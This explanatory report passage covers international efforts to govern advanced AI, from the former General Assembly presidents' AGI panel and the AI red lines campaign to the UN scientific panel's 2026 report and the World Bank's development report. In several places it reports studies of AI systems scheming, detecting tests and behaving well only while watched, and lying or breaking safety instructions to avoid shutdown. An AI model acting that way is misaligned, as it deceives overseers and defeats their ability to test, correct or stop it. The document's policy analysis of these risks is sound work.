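Eight months later Yang received a similar request from the Council of Presidents of the United Nations General Assembly (UNCPGA), whose members used to hold his post. The council has no part in the Assembly's decisions. David Wood's blog post *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025) compares it to Britain's House of Lords, which has more power because it can amend and delay legislation. In April 2025 the former presidents were still hoping for an invitation to attend as permanent observers, according to UNCPGA's *Bratislava Declaration* (2025).

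Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project, spoke to the former presidents in Seoul about seven weeks after the open letter. In *Mini Trip Report Korea*, Glenn (2024) wrote that they had decided to form a group to prepare a statement on AGI for the Assembly's president, which would lead to a special session, and that he would help to shape it. The council's chairman, Han Seung-soo of South Korea, then appointed a panel of experts, with Glenn as its chair. Glenn, who had petitioned the Assembly's president in September, was soon preparing advice for the president.

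The panel's terms of reference largely determined its conclusions in advance. Members were to raise awareness, focus on AGI rather than existing AI, and "stress the urgency" of dealing with AGI. The terms even described a special session as probably the fastest and most cost-effective way to start a global dialogue. By contrast, governments had wanted no policy recommendations in Bengio's safety report.

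Several of the nine panel members, including Bengio, Stuart Russell and Jaan Tallinn, had already advised international organisations. Another member, Xue Lan, chaired China's national expert committee on AI governance. The panel was well qualified to explain why AGI might be dangerous, but it did not represent the range of expert opinion on whether AGI was coming.

The members met online from January 2025 and prepared an interim report for the council's meeting in Bratislava in April. Fourteen former presidents attended, a record. They welcomed the report, asked the panel to finish it and wanted their chairman to send it to Yang "for consideration and further action". Their declaration had one paragraph on AGI and also dealt with Gaza, Ukraine, Sudan and the choice of the next Secretary-General. Slovakia, the host, had the declaration circulated as an Assembly document, but that did not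 commit Slovakia or anyone else to a session on AGI.

### The panel's case

The Millennium Project published the final report, *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, on 28 May 2025. The Spanish translation is UNCPGA's *Gobernanza de la Transición hacia la Inteligencia Artificial General (IAG)* (2025).

The panel defined AGI in more than one way. In the summary, AGI meant systems that can equal or surpass human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks, and in the introduction, systems that do so in most cognitive tasks. According to the terms of reference, no definition was universally accepted, but they described an AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on new problems. These descriptions fit different systems. For example, a model that outperforms people at translation, programming and law exams might meet the summary's definition without being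 able to edit its own code.

A year later this had become a practical difficulty, because a government that had agreed in 2025 to act "before AGI" would have been arguing about whether it was too late. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of slides for the former presidents, Glenn (2026) split AGI into three stages and noted that some people thought AGI, as the summary defined it, had already arrived. He put the second stage, in which a system rewrites its own code and improves itself, two to five years away.

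Every member of the panel believed that AGI could possibly arrive within the decade. This is a modest claim, since people can agree that something is possible while disagreeing widely about how likely it is. But the panel also wrote that many leading experts thought all the risks it listed could materialise in the same period. It gave no probability for either statement.

The summary's only footnote cites METR's study of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. The panel did not argue that the study's trend in software tasks would continue or extend to other abilities. The panel also pointed to the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies were spending, which shows what investors hope for.

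The panel had more direct evidence on control. It cited experiments in which leading models covertly pursued goals their users had not intended ("scheming"), and others in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 often recognised that researchers were testing it. The tests were artificial, but they gave officials experimental results to examine as well as a forecast.

The panel listed six things that could happen if governments did nothing:

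- AGI could escape human control, with no way to restore it.
- States or terrorists could use it to build weapons of mass destruction, and swarms of weapons under its control could amount to a new kind.
- Attackers could use it against power grids, banks, hospitals and other critical systems.
- A few countries or companies could gain extreme wealth and power, leading to mass unemployment, weaker democracies and possibly war.
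- AGI could develop its own goals and seek power over people, threatening humanity's existence.
- Humanity could lose AGI's benefits, from new medical treatments to an end to poverty.

Loss of control is central to the first and fifth items, which overlap. The second, third and fourth would worry even officials who expect AI always to remain under someone's control. The last gives poorer countries a reason to attend a session that might otherwise seem to be about companies in California and China.

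### What became of the recommendations

The panel wanted a special session to consider four proposals. The report listed no sponsoring government, budget or timetable for any of them. The table compares them with the position Glenn described to the former presidents in May 2026.

| Request | Intended purpose | Position in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Special session on AGI | Inform world leaders and start negotiations | Glenn still listed a request by member states as a point for discussion |
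| Global AGI observatory | Track research and give governments early warning | Missing from Glenn's list of next steps, which included an AGI working group in the UN's scientific panel |
| International certification | Verify that AGI is secure, controllable and honest | Glenn suggested that the Inter-Parliamentary Union prepare model laws for national licensing |
| Framework convention | Set tiers of risk, with red lines and stronger measures for higher tiers | Panel member José Jaime Villalobos was leading work on a draft treaty at the Future of Life Institute |
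| Feasibility study for a UN agency | Examine something like the International Atomic Energy Agency | Glenn suggested a resolution to have a "committee of the willing" write the study |

A year after publication, the Assembly had adopted none of the requests. The most concrete news Glenn reported was about another charity's work. The committee of the willing had already appeared in the 2024 open letter.

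The campaign gained access to senior people. In *Mini Trip Report*, Glenn (2025) described a dinner in September 2025 at which the former presidents discussed AGI with Annalena Baerbock, Yang's successor, and said briefings for UN members were being arranged. The Millennium Project (2025) thought that week's meetings were "paving the way" for an informal group of countries. But in an update eight months later, Glenn named no country that had joined such a group or offered to sponsor a session. In *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, a set of slides for supporters, Glenn urged them to write to their presidents and foreign ministers, and hoped to have an agency and national licensing within three years. The appeal was sensible, since only governments could make the request, but it also showed that the campaign was still looking for its first sponsor.

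The working group was a more modest goal, because the General Assembly had already created the scientific panel and Bengio had become one of its chairs. Glenn quoted him as regretting that the panel had no group on AGI, although one group was studying misalignment and related safety problems. Bengio said that most members cared more about present harms, inequality and concentrated power, and that some resisted anything more hypothetical. He expected them to mention deception by AI but not loss of control as a plausible consequence. The resistance came from ordinary academics as well as members with links to industry, so commercial interests cannot fully explain it.

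The campaign had reached the level of a mention on the scale of uptake. The panel produced a study, but the former presidents had no authority to commission one for the UN.

### How a panel's report became a UN warning

Some news reports presented the warning as coming from the United Nations itself. The Indian broadcaster NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* began, "The United Nations has warned about human-level artificial intelligence." It named the council in the next sentence but did not explain that its members no longer held office. Oneindia's *UN Flags Risks Of Advancing Human-Like AI, Calls For Urgent Action* likewise attributed a "cautionary statement" to the United Nations. Radiance News' *UN Sounds Alarm as AI Nears Human-Like Intelligence* (2025), citing NDTV, went further, saying that the UN's "top leadership" had urged immediate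 action.

It is easy to mistake the panel for a UN body because the council has the General Assembly in its name and "High-Level Expert Panel" sounds much like the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body. The Millennium Project's announcement, *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025), correctly presented the report as advice to the UN and invited readers to pass it to journalists and foreign ministries.

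Borrowed authority has advantages for a small organisation. Journalists cover a UN warning more readily than a think tank's, and an official can forward a document from former Assembly presidents without seeming eccentric. By November 2025 the report was available in nine languages. The same request, first made in an open letter, had also been raised within a year at a dinner with the Assembly's president, which the Millennium Project would have struggled to achieve under its own name.

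That authority is weak, however, because no resolution authorised the warning, and a diplomat who reads the headline will find this out. Member states guard their right to decide what the UN works on, and some may resent the suggestion that it has already taken a position. The headlines could also mislead people who share the panel's fears into thinking that the UN is dealing with AGI, when a government still has to ask it to.

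### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Another campaign avoided the term AGI and asked governments to agree on what AI must never do. Two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) on 22 September, as the General Assembly's annual high-level week began. Mark Nitzberg, of Russell's research centre at Berkeley, was also an organiser. The signatories urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

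More than 200 prominent people signed at the launch, and the number later passed 300. They included 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or Turing Award, and 11 former heads of state and ministers, such as Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia. OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's head of information security, and leading Chinese researchers including Xue Lan signed. Gary Marcus, who had played down the abilities of machines in Geneva in 2017, signed too. The campaigns overlapped, since Bengio and Russell signed and the Millennium Project was among more than 90 supporting organisations.

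The call drew broad support partly because of its wording. The organisers did not endorse any specific red line and left the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Their examples ranged from AI control of nuclear launches to mass surveillance and the sexual exploitation of children. Two examples dealt directly with loss of control and would ban systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, and systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of them. Someone could sign because of any of these dangers, as with the 2023 extinction statement.

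The former leaders brought prestige, but they could no longer instruct a delegation to propose a resolution, so the organisers spent the following months approaching governments. By their own account, they engaged diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops in five countries within six months. Representatives of the European Union, the United Kingdom, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada, Denmark and UNESCO took part, but none is listed in the account as having endorsed the call. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, went furthest, making red lines the subject of a subgroup in its network of civil society organisations and academics. This gave those outside groups, but not member states, a regular place to discuss the subject.

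The organisers reported that every workshop independently identified the same six dangers, including loss of control. This is encouraging for advocates because official documents often drop that danger, but people who attend a workshop on red lines are already inclined to support them. The organisers also listed world leaders as having supported binding limits on AI since the campaign's launch. The list included Pope Francis, who died five months before the launch, so at least part of it cannot be a response to the campaign.

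### Whether the campaign met its deadline

At the end of July 2026, five months before the deadline, the campaign's website reported no agreement on red lines and no government that had committed to negotiating one. The organisers had hoped that states would endorse a first set of red lines at the AI Impact Summit in India in February. Their later account mentions only a meeting they held in Delhi during the summit.

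Even the organisers' most hopeful timetable would also have missed the demand for an operational, enforceable agreement by 31 December 2026. Under that timetable, the year would end with a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or with a statement by a group of ministers launching them. A treaty and an independent body to oversee it would come later. Glenn's panel had assumed that setting up international governance would take years.

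Negotiations could still have started in the second half of the year. The organisers pointed to the Assembly's September session and France's presidency of the G7 as opportunities, and the Bridgetown summit offered governments another. But opening talks would have met only the organisers' own milestone, not the one in the text that 300 people had signed.

The campaign may have had more influence through the people it brought together. The United Nations later presented two signatories, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, as co-chairs of its scientific panel. Their appointments do not show that the call persuaded anyone. Bengio's account of his colleagues also suggests that a sympathetic chair cannot set the agenda alone.

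### Is it better to ask directly?

*Why AGI Should be the World's Top Priority*, Glenn's essay for a foreign policy journal, makes the main argument for asking the UN directly for action. Glenn calls it short-sighted to delay new UN bodies, as some people suggest, until it is clearer which gaps existing agencies leave, because agreements take years and developers will not wait for them. He compares AGI with global warming, a danger people have known about for decades without bringing it under control. His argument is persuasive on preparation, since early talks would do little harm if AGI comes late, but less persuasive on a new UN agency, which governments would have to design around a technology whose risks they cannot yet describe.

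Naming the problem also makes it easier to see whether governments are neglecting it. Anyone can check what became of the panel's five requests and the red lines deadline, whereas nobody can say whether governments have failed to respond to the warning signs that the Secretary-General's advisory body listed. Both campaigns have also left proposals in circulation that a delegate could take up after an accident, and Kingdon would consider this preparation essential.

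Neither campaign, however, secured the institutional demand that the UN needs in order to act. The AGI panel had not worked out the details that the Assembly's new rules require of a proposal, so a sympathetic ambassador would have had to work them out alone. Definitions are also an obstacle, because under a convention on AGI every state could dispute whether its own systems qualify. Red lines avoid that dispute but raise others, such as how much a system must improve itself before the improvement counts as "significant".

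The panel listed the feasibility study last, after a convention and a worldwide certification system, but it was the most practical request. A single government could propose it, it would cost little, and states could vote for it without agreeing that AGI is near or even possible.

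## The UN scientific panel and the Geneva dialogue, 2025 to July 2026

In May 2026 the campaigners for a special session on AGI were still looking for a government to request one. By then the UN had a scientific panel on AI that must report every year, whether or not governments are worried about AI at the time. Governments had promised such a panel in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 and negotiated its terms between January and August 2025.

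A mandate keeps a subject on the agenda by creating recurring duties, so nobody has to persuade governments to hold each new meeting. The UN General Assembly's resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and gave it such duties. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must publish a summary report each year and present it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting that the resolution also set up. The panel's two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, also update the Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views.

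This makes the panel a standing body on the scale of uptake, though not a very secure one. The Assembly may reconsider both the panel and the Dialogue when it reviews the Compact in its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. The resolution gave the UN secretariat no new money for them, so the panel has relied on donations. The subject that has gained a lasting place is AI in general, and the panel's members decide how much to write about where AI is heading, within limits that governments set in 2025.

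### What governments took out of the mandate

Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations. Under an early outline, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (February 2025), the panel would have assessed AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and impacts. It would also have scanned the horizon for "future directions" and given early warnings about fast-moving technologies.

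The first full draft, in March, kept the word "capabilities" but replaced early warnings with a general promise of "timely and adaptive outputs". The International Chamber of Commerce, a business association, asked governments to make clear that the panel would do no new research and would only collect and explain what others had found (ICC, 2025). In the next draft, of 15 May, the panel would review existing research on opportunities, risks and impacts, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a summary by a civil society project on digital policy. That draft also dropped the word "capabilities". The chamber's suggested wording had kept it, so it is unclear who wanted that change.

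Negotiators excluded military uses of AI in stages. In the United Nations' 4 June draft, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), "non-military domain" described only the Compact. The 24 June draft applied the term to the resolution itself, and the 17 July draft applied it to everything the panel and the Dialogue do. The June drafts also added a requirement that the panel's report be "non-prescriptive", as CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* pointed out.

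| | Outline, February 2025 | Drafts, June and July | Resolution, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the panel assesses | Opportunities, risks, impacts and capabilities | Opportunities, risks and impacts | Opportunities, risks and impacts |
| Looking ahead | Horizon scanning and early warnings | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| New research | Allowed on gaps in countries' capacity | Review of existing research only | Review of existing research only |
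| Advice to governments | No stated limit | Non-prescriptive | Non-prescriptive |
| Military uses | Not mentioned | Excluded from 24 June | Excluded |
| What the Dialogue leads to | Non-binding outputs | A chapter in the Compact's review, then an Assembly resolution, then a negotiated declaration | "Common understandings" reached in consultations |

Negotiators deleted the word "capabilities", but this turned out to matter little. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) still described its mandate as covering "the state, risks and capabilities of AI", and it would be hard to assess the risks of AI without saying what AI can do. The loss of horizon scanning matters more because, although the panel may still look ahead, governments that want it to do so have no clause to cite.

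Governments did not define "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The climate panel describes its own work in nearly the same words, which are usually taken to mean that scientists may explain the consequences of a choice but may not tell governments which choice to make. The AI panel could therefore report that developers cannot reliably shut down a certain kind of system, but could not recommend that governments ban such systems, negotiate a treaty or halt training.

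In practice the panel applied the rule against making recommendations loosely. It wrote that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. It also wrote that liability, oversight and incident reporting had to adapt so that society does not build systems "with a potential for catastrophic harm". These statements are effectively recommendations, and the panel will probably keep applying the rule loosely until a government insists on it.

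The military exclusion has had more effect, although it appears only in the preamble, which normally gives background in a UN resolution. The panel quoted the exclusion and left out autonomous weapons and all other military applications. It also treated the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as outside its mandate where it concerns the military.

Global Partners Digital (2025) had warned during the negotiations that such a limit could leave out many dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses. The panel avoided part of this problem by writing about cyberattacks in civilian terms. It devoted more than a page to Anthropic's Mythos model, which found a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for its security. But the panel cannot examine the same model's use in an army's command system, where a loss of control could be especially dangerous. Governments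 discuss military uses separately. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that they met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, three weeks before the Dialogue, in the first such meeting under UN auspices.

### Forty members from 2,600 candidates

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. The European Union said this consensus sent "a strong signal to the world" that the UN was still relevant, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

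More than 2,600 people then became candidates for the panel's 40 places. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported that ITU, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies reviewed them. Guterres recommended a list of 40. The May draft would have left the choice to an independent committee, with governments electing half the committee and the Secretary-General appointing the other half. The final rules required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, excluded UN employees, and allowed no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation.

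The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two members each. According to the panel, companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models. Therefore, 36 of the members are nationals of countries that mostly use advanced AI built elsewhere. The members chose Yoshua Bengio as co-chair alongside Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

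The Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026, this time with a vote, because the United States asked for one. The appointments passed by 117 to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. A further 72 members did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said managed a state-owned bank.

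The US delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The delegate was objecting to any UN work on AI, so leaving out loss of control would not have resolved the objection. The panel could start without American consent, and two Americans serve on it. But it reviews existing research, and much of the most important evidence about advanced AI is in unpublished tests inside American companies. US opposition makes it less likely that anyone will order those companies to share that evidence.

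### The Preliminary Report

The panel released its Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026, three months after its members first met. They had held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. They described the text as a broad consensus that no member had to endorse in full, and no government had to approve it. Their first comprehensive report is due in 2027. The findings fall into seven domains:

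- AI science, advances and trajectories;
- applications in science, health, education and agriculture;
- economic implications;
- security, systems and environmental implications;
- human rights, information and democracy;
- cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety;
- management, governance and reliability.

Long-range questions have no domain of their own. One chapter covers both the future of AI and how language models work. Loss of control comes under security, in a chapter that also covers electronic waste, and the oversight of agents comes under management.

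By a rough count, nine of the report's 39 pages of text concern development, the economy and divides between countries, and another nine concern rights, information, culture and children. The passages on where AI is heading, deceptive systems and loss of control total only two or three pages, but some of them are in the executive summary, which far more officials will read than the chapter on language models. The Secretary-General's advisory body gave these subjects less space in 2024.

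### What the panel wrote about where AI is heading

The panel cited measurements to support its claim that AI improvement had not slowed and was "potentially accelerating". On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. The panel also reproduced METR's data showing that the length of software tasks AI can complete had doubled every 4.6 months since October 2024, compared with every 6.6 months before.

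The panel forecast that, if this trend continues, AI agents will soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks. This was cautious, since METR's February figure of 12 hours was already a day and a half of a programmer's work, and less than two doublings short of a full working week. However, that figure assumes only a 50 per cent success rate, so an employer could not yet rely on an agent to finish a week's work.

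The longer-range forecasts take up half a page and are much less careful. In the short term, the panel anticipated larger models and early agents handling real tasks. In the medium term, it anticipated networks of agents, AI combined with robots, mature tools for inspecting models and "established governance frameworks". In the long term, it listed agents that organise and improve themselves, and exponential acceleration of the technology. It gave no dates or probabilities, and the only source it cited in this passage supports a remark about energy and data shortages.

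The medium-term list treats governance as another technical milestone on its way, although most of the panel's readers must settle whether governments will agree on any governance. The OECD's scenarios, published five months earlier, gave dates and task lengths, so readers could soon see that some were out of date. The panel's "long-term" has no date, so nobody will be able to check it in the same way. The panel mentioned AGI and superintelligence only once, in a list of things people have meant by AI.

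### What the panel wrote about loss of control

The panel went further on loss of control than Bengio had predicted in May. It wrote in its executive summary that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Its first example is misuse by private individuals, for instance in fraud or biotechnology. Its second is loss of control. According to the panel, the field lacks reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and some systems in laboratories have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

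In the chapter on agents, the panel dropped the word "may" and wrote that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as people give systems more agency. It added that oversight cannot adequately manage this risk, because a system might be pursuing hidden goals or behaving well only while it is being tested. The panel also wrote that AI agents did better than human researchers on research engineering tasks of up to two hours, though they succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks, and that AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75 per cent of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress and make loss of control more likely, because systems that "might eventually outsmart humans" are harder to control. The panel qualified this argument with "reportedly", "some forecasters" and "might eventually", so members who doubted it could still sign.

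The sources behind these passages are uneven. The panel cited experiments published in 2025 for its statement that models can recognise tests, and a 2024 literature survey for its statement that models lie and cheat to avoid shutdown. It gave no reference for its central claim, that existing oversight cannot manage the risk of losing control. In a later chapter, it made the milder claim that methods for keeping control "remain underdeveloped", citing a 2015 paper that predates today's language models.

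The age of the panel's sources does not make its claims wrong. The International AI Safety Report drew on much newer evidence that testing is unreliable. But an official who doubts the panel's warning will look at the footnotes first, and they are easier to criticise than the claim itself. The panel had three months to cover seven domains, which may partly explain its reliance on older sources.

The panel was also vague about what a loss of control would be like. It did not mention extinction, describe how events might unfold or consider whether people could recover. One minister could take the passages to mean that AI agents are unreliable software that needs better testing, while another could take them as a warning about the survival of humanity. This ambiguity probably helped 40 people from 37 countries to agree on the text.

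### The gaps the panel listed

Under "Evidence gaps" the panel gave examples of questions on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions. It did not know whether productivity gains on single tasks would add up to gains for whole economies, or how labour markets would change. The risk that terrorists or other non-state groups could use AI to make biological weapons remained poorly understood. There was no standard way of measuring AI's use of energy, water and minerals, and the effects of its global supply chain needed more study. There was little evidence that laws and codes of conduct work in practice. The panel could say little about how AI affects people and societies over time, since most studies cover only a single point in time.

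This list includes neither loss of control nor the future pace of AI. The first omission is strange, because elsewhere in the report the panel called keeping agents controllable an unsolved problem. Perhaps it considered the lack of reliable methods an established finding rather than a gap. But officials and foundations use such lists to decide what research to fund, and this one gives them no reason to fund research on control.

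The panel's thematic briefs were to have a similar emphasis. It planned briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance, and possibly on AI in space, quantum technology, courts and financial markets. It left room for other subjects and invited member states to set it new tasks, so a government that wanted a brief on loss of control could ask for one. Under "Scope of mandate", the panel discussed only the exclusion of military uses. Its members therefore chose to leave out long-range risk, and they could add it without a new resolution.

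### The evidence dilemma in the panel's version

The panel took the idea of an evidence dilemma from the International AI Safety Report, which warns that proof may come too late to act on. It then explained in more detail why the evidence is late. Companies know the most about their own systems and largely design the tests of them. Models may have memorised the published answers. Many tests are now too easy to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Agents are hard to test because they work for long periods in environments that a laboratory cannot easily copy.

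All of this delays the evidence, but deception is worse because it can make the evidence false. If a model detects a test and behaves well until the test ends, testers will be reassured when they should be alarmed, and repeating the test will reassure them further.

The panel nevertheless considered the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It wanted more realistic tests, better methods for looking inside models, and monitoring after release, including incident reports. These measures should work for harms that start small. If a chatbot gives patients bad advice, monitoring will reveal early cases and a health ministry can react before there are many more. The measures are less convincing for a single, irreversible loss of control. Looking inside models might expose a deceptive one in time, but outsiders can inspect a commercial model this way only if its developer lets them.

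Elsewhere the panel acknowledged that mistakes with AI "are not always reversible", and in the same paragraph it wrote that most of the instruments needed to govern AI already exist. Even if it meant only legal instruments, the second claim is hard to reconcile with its finding that there is no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. A law can require human oversight, but a company cannot comply if nobody knows how to provide it.

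The panel described the dilemma but could not tell governments whether to act early or wait, because that would have been prescriptive. Guterres, who was not under this restriction, said in the press release that "the cost of waiting is rising" and urged leaders to act without delay (United Nations, 2026).

### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place at Geneva's Palexpo convention centre on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside ITU's AI for Good summit. Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia chaired it. According to the United Nations (2026), six months of consultations had brought in more than 1,500 written submissions from governments, companies, civil society and individuals in every UN region. The programme had four themes: AI's opportunities and implications; bridging AI divides; safe, secure and trustworthy AI; and human rights. The panel presented its report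 on the first day.

None of the themes was devoted to long-range risk, largely because of the resolution. In it, governments had asked the Dialogue to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and to help close digital divides, and had listed seven subjects from which the co-chairs chose the themes. The co-chairs did not choose "robust human oversight", the subject closest to loss of control. Delegates could still raise loss of control under safe and trustworthy AI, but that theme's time was shared with all other safety issues.

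The panel's report also came too late to have much effect on the Geneva programme. The UN had announced the themes by 15 June, and the panel released its report on 1 July, five days before the meeting began. The panel can influence the agenda of the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, if the new co-chairs want it to.

Governments also showed little demand for work on long-range risks. They had said what they wanted from the panel and the Dialogue when the Assembly created both in August 2025 and when it appointed the panel's members in February 2026. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc that speaks for most developing countries and has a large majority in the Assembly, wanted those countries to have a fair part in shaping AI governance and to get help building their capacity. China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as "a core issue", and Iran wanted developing countries to have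 a voice and impartial scientific guidance.

European governments talked mainly about how the panel should work. The European Union stressed the panel's independence and scientific quality, and wanted companies and civil society to take part in the Dialogue. Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit on the safety of frontier AI, asked the panel's members to publish their rules for writing reports and settling disagreements. These requests were sensible, but they left others to choose the subject matter. The UN's summaries of the two meetings contain no statements about people losing control of AI. Britain might have been expected to raise the issue, but it and its allies already had the International AI Safety Report for that purpose and may have seen no need to use up goodwill on it at the UN.

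### How people received the warning

The press release used stronger wording than the report. In it, Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users". Ressa spoke of risks "to our species", the closest anyone at the launch came to mentioning extinction. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, whose office coordinates the panel's secretariat, talked about divides, displaced workers and dependent communities.

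Journalists preferred Bengio's version. A Reuters story in Business Standard, *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026), opened with the lack of any guarantee against catastrophe and attributed that warning to the whole panel. The Kurdish outlet Rudaw began with the lack of a guarantee that AI will stay under human control. This coverage was fairer than the 2025 headlines about the former Assembly presidents' AGI report, since the Assembly did appoint these scientists and the panel's report does contain a warning. But readers could not have told from the coverage that most of the panel's report is about health, schools, languages, elections and jobs.

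Others emphasised the agreement among the panel's members. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the report's true value was the high degree of consensus that experts from different countries reached in so short a time. Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, reported that the co-chairs also called it a common baseline for all governments. On this view, the content of the warning about control was familiar, and it matters more that scientists from China, Russia, Iran and the United States put their names to it together. A diplomat can now raise loss of control by quoting a panel that the Assembly appointed, instead of relying on a British summit or a charity.

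### The comparison with the climate panel

Guterres had suggested the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a model in 2023, and much of the AI panel's design follows it. Both panels review existing research rather than doing their own. Both inform policy without prescribing it, and both include scientists from rich and poor countries, so that governments cannot easily dismiss the findings as another region's propaganda. The comparison also suggests that a panel can be useful while governments disagree about what to do, if it helps them accept the same description of the problem.

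The AI panel is freer than the IPCC in one respect, because its members made the final decisions on their text. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which gives the summaries political weight but lets a reluctant government soften them. The drawback of the AI panel's freedom is that no government has accepted the findings, and the report carries a notice that it does not represent the views of the UN.

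The IPCC reports to governments that negotiate under a climate treaty, while the AI panel reports to a two-day meeting that the co-chairs summarise. In the drafts of June and July 2025, the process led to an Assembly resolution on AI governance, and later to a negotiated declaration. The final text provides only for consultations on "common understandings", which will feed into the Compact's review.

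The comparison is also weak on access to evidence. Climate scientists have temperature records from public weather services, which anyone can check, but AI companies can withhold evidence of how their models behave. The AI panel reported that private companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, and that government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share.

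The comparison fails most clearly on speed. The IPCC takes several years over each major assessment, which is tolerable because the physics stays the same and the climate changes slowly compared with the reports. The AI panel publishes every year, but if the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, as the panel wrote, it grows three- to eightfold between reports. The panel itself warned that its figures on AI's ability to do AI research were "a floor, not a ceiling", because systems had improved since the studies appeared.

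Thematic briefs are the obvious remedy, since the panel can issue them whenever it thinks necessary. It wrote its first report in three months, so a brief on a single question could presumably be ready in weeks. But a brief can only review published research, so it would miss a developer's finding that a new model resists correction if the developer kept the test results private.

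## The World Bank and the IMF: AI as a development question, 2023 to 2026

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), titled "The Promise of Artificial Intelligence", came out on 4 August, five weeks after the UN's scientific panel warned that the field lacked reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. The report covers what AI means for the 6.8 billion people in low- and middle-income countries. In the foreword, the Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, treated the fear that AI could "one day doom humanity" as a matter for rich countries. He wrote that developing countries had to worry instead about being late for another technological revolution.

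No single client commissions this annual report, so Gill's staff had unusual freedom to choose the question. They dealt with AGI in one paragraph near the end of the Overview. They wrote that someone who listens to leading AI companies or technology podcasts might think AGI was "just around the corner". They declined to predict whether or when it would arrive, and asked instead how countries can use AI to improve people's lives. They reasoned that for developing countries the answer depends less on how capable AI becomes than on how widely, effectively and responsibly people use it.

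The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026 Concept Note* had the working title "Artificial Intelligence for Development". According to the World Bank's *Reproducibility package for World Development Report 2026* (2026), the aim was to give a developing-country perspective on a subject that researchers and policymakers had mostly discussed for high-income countries. Long-range AI risk was therefore probably never part of the plan. At the UN, by contrast, governments had removed horizon scanning from the scientific panel's mandate during negotiations.

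The team had advisers who could have raised it. Yi Zeng, who warned the Security Council of human extinction in 2023, sat on the report's 17-member academic committee. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, and several prominent labour economists were also members. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, belonged to a separate high-level panel of ministers, executives and officials.

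### Adopt, adapt, advance

The Bank treats AI as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the whole economy, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. Steam power took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. But by April 2025 only 0.7 per cent of internet users in low-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with nearly 25 per cent in high-income ones.

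From this history the team drew a sequence of three steps, each of which needs more money, skills and infrastructure than the last.

Countries first adopt tools that already exist. In Bangladesh, for example, AI-generated medical imaging increased the number of patients screened each day for a diabetic eye disease by nearly 40 per cent.

Next, they adapt tools to local languages, laws and working conditions. The team gave the example of a medical tool in Nigeria that recommended too many laboratory tests because it had been trained on data from rich countries. In Ghana, a mathematics tutor called Rori works by text message on basic phones. Pupils who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly a year of learning, at a cost of about five dollars per pupil.

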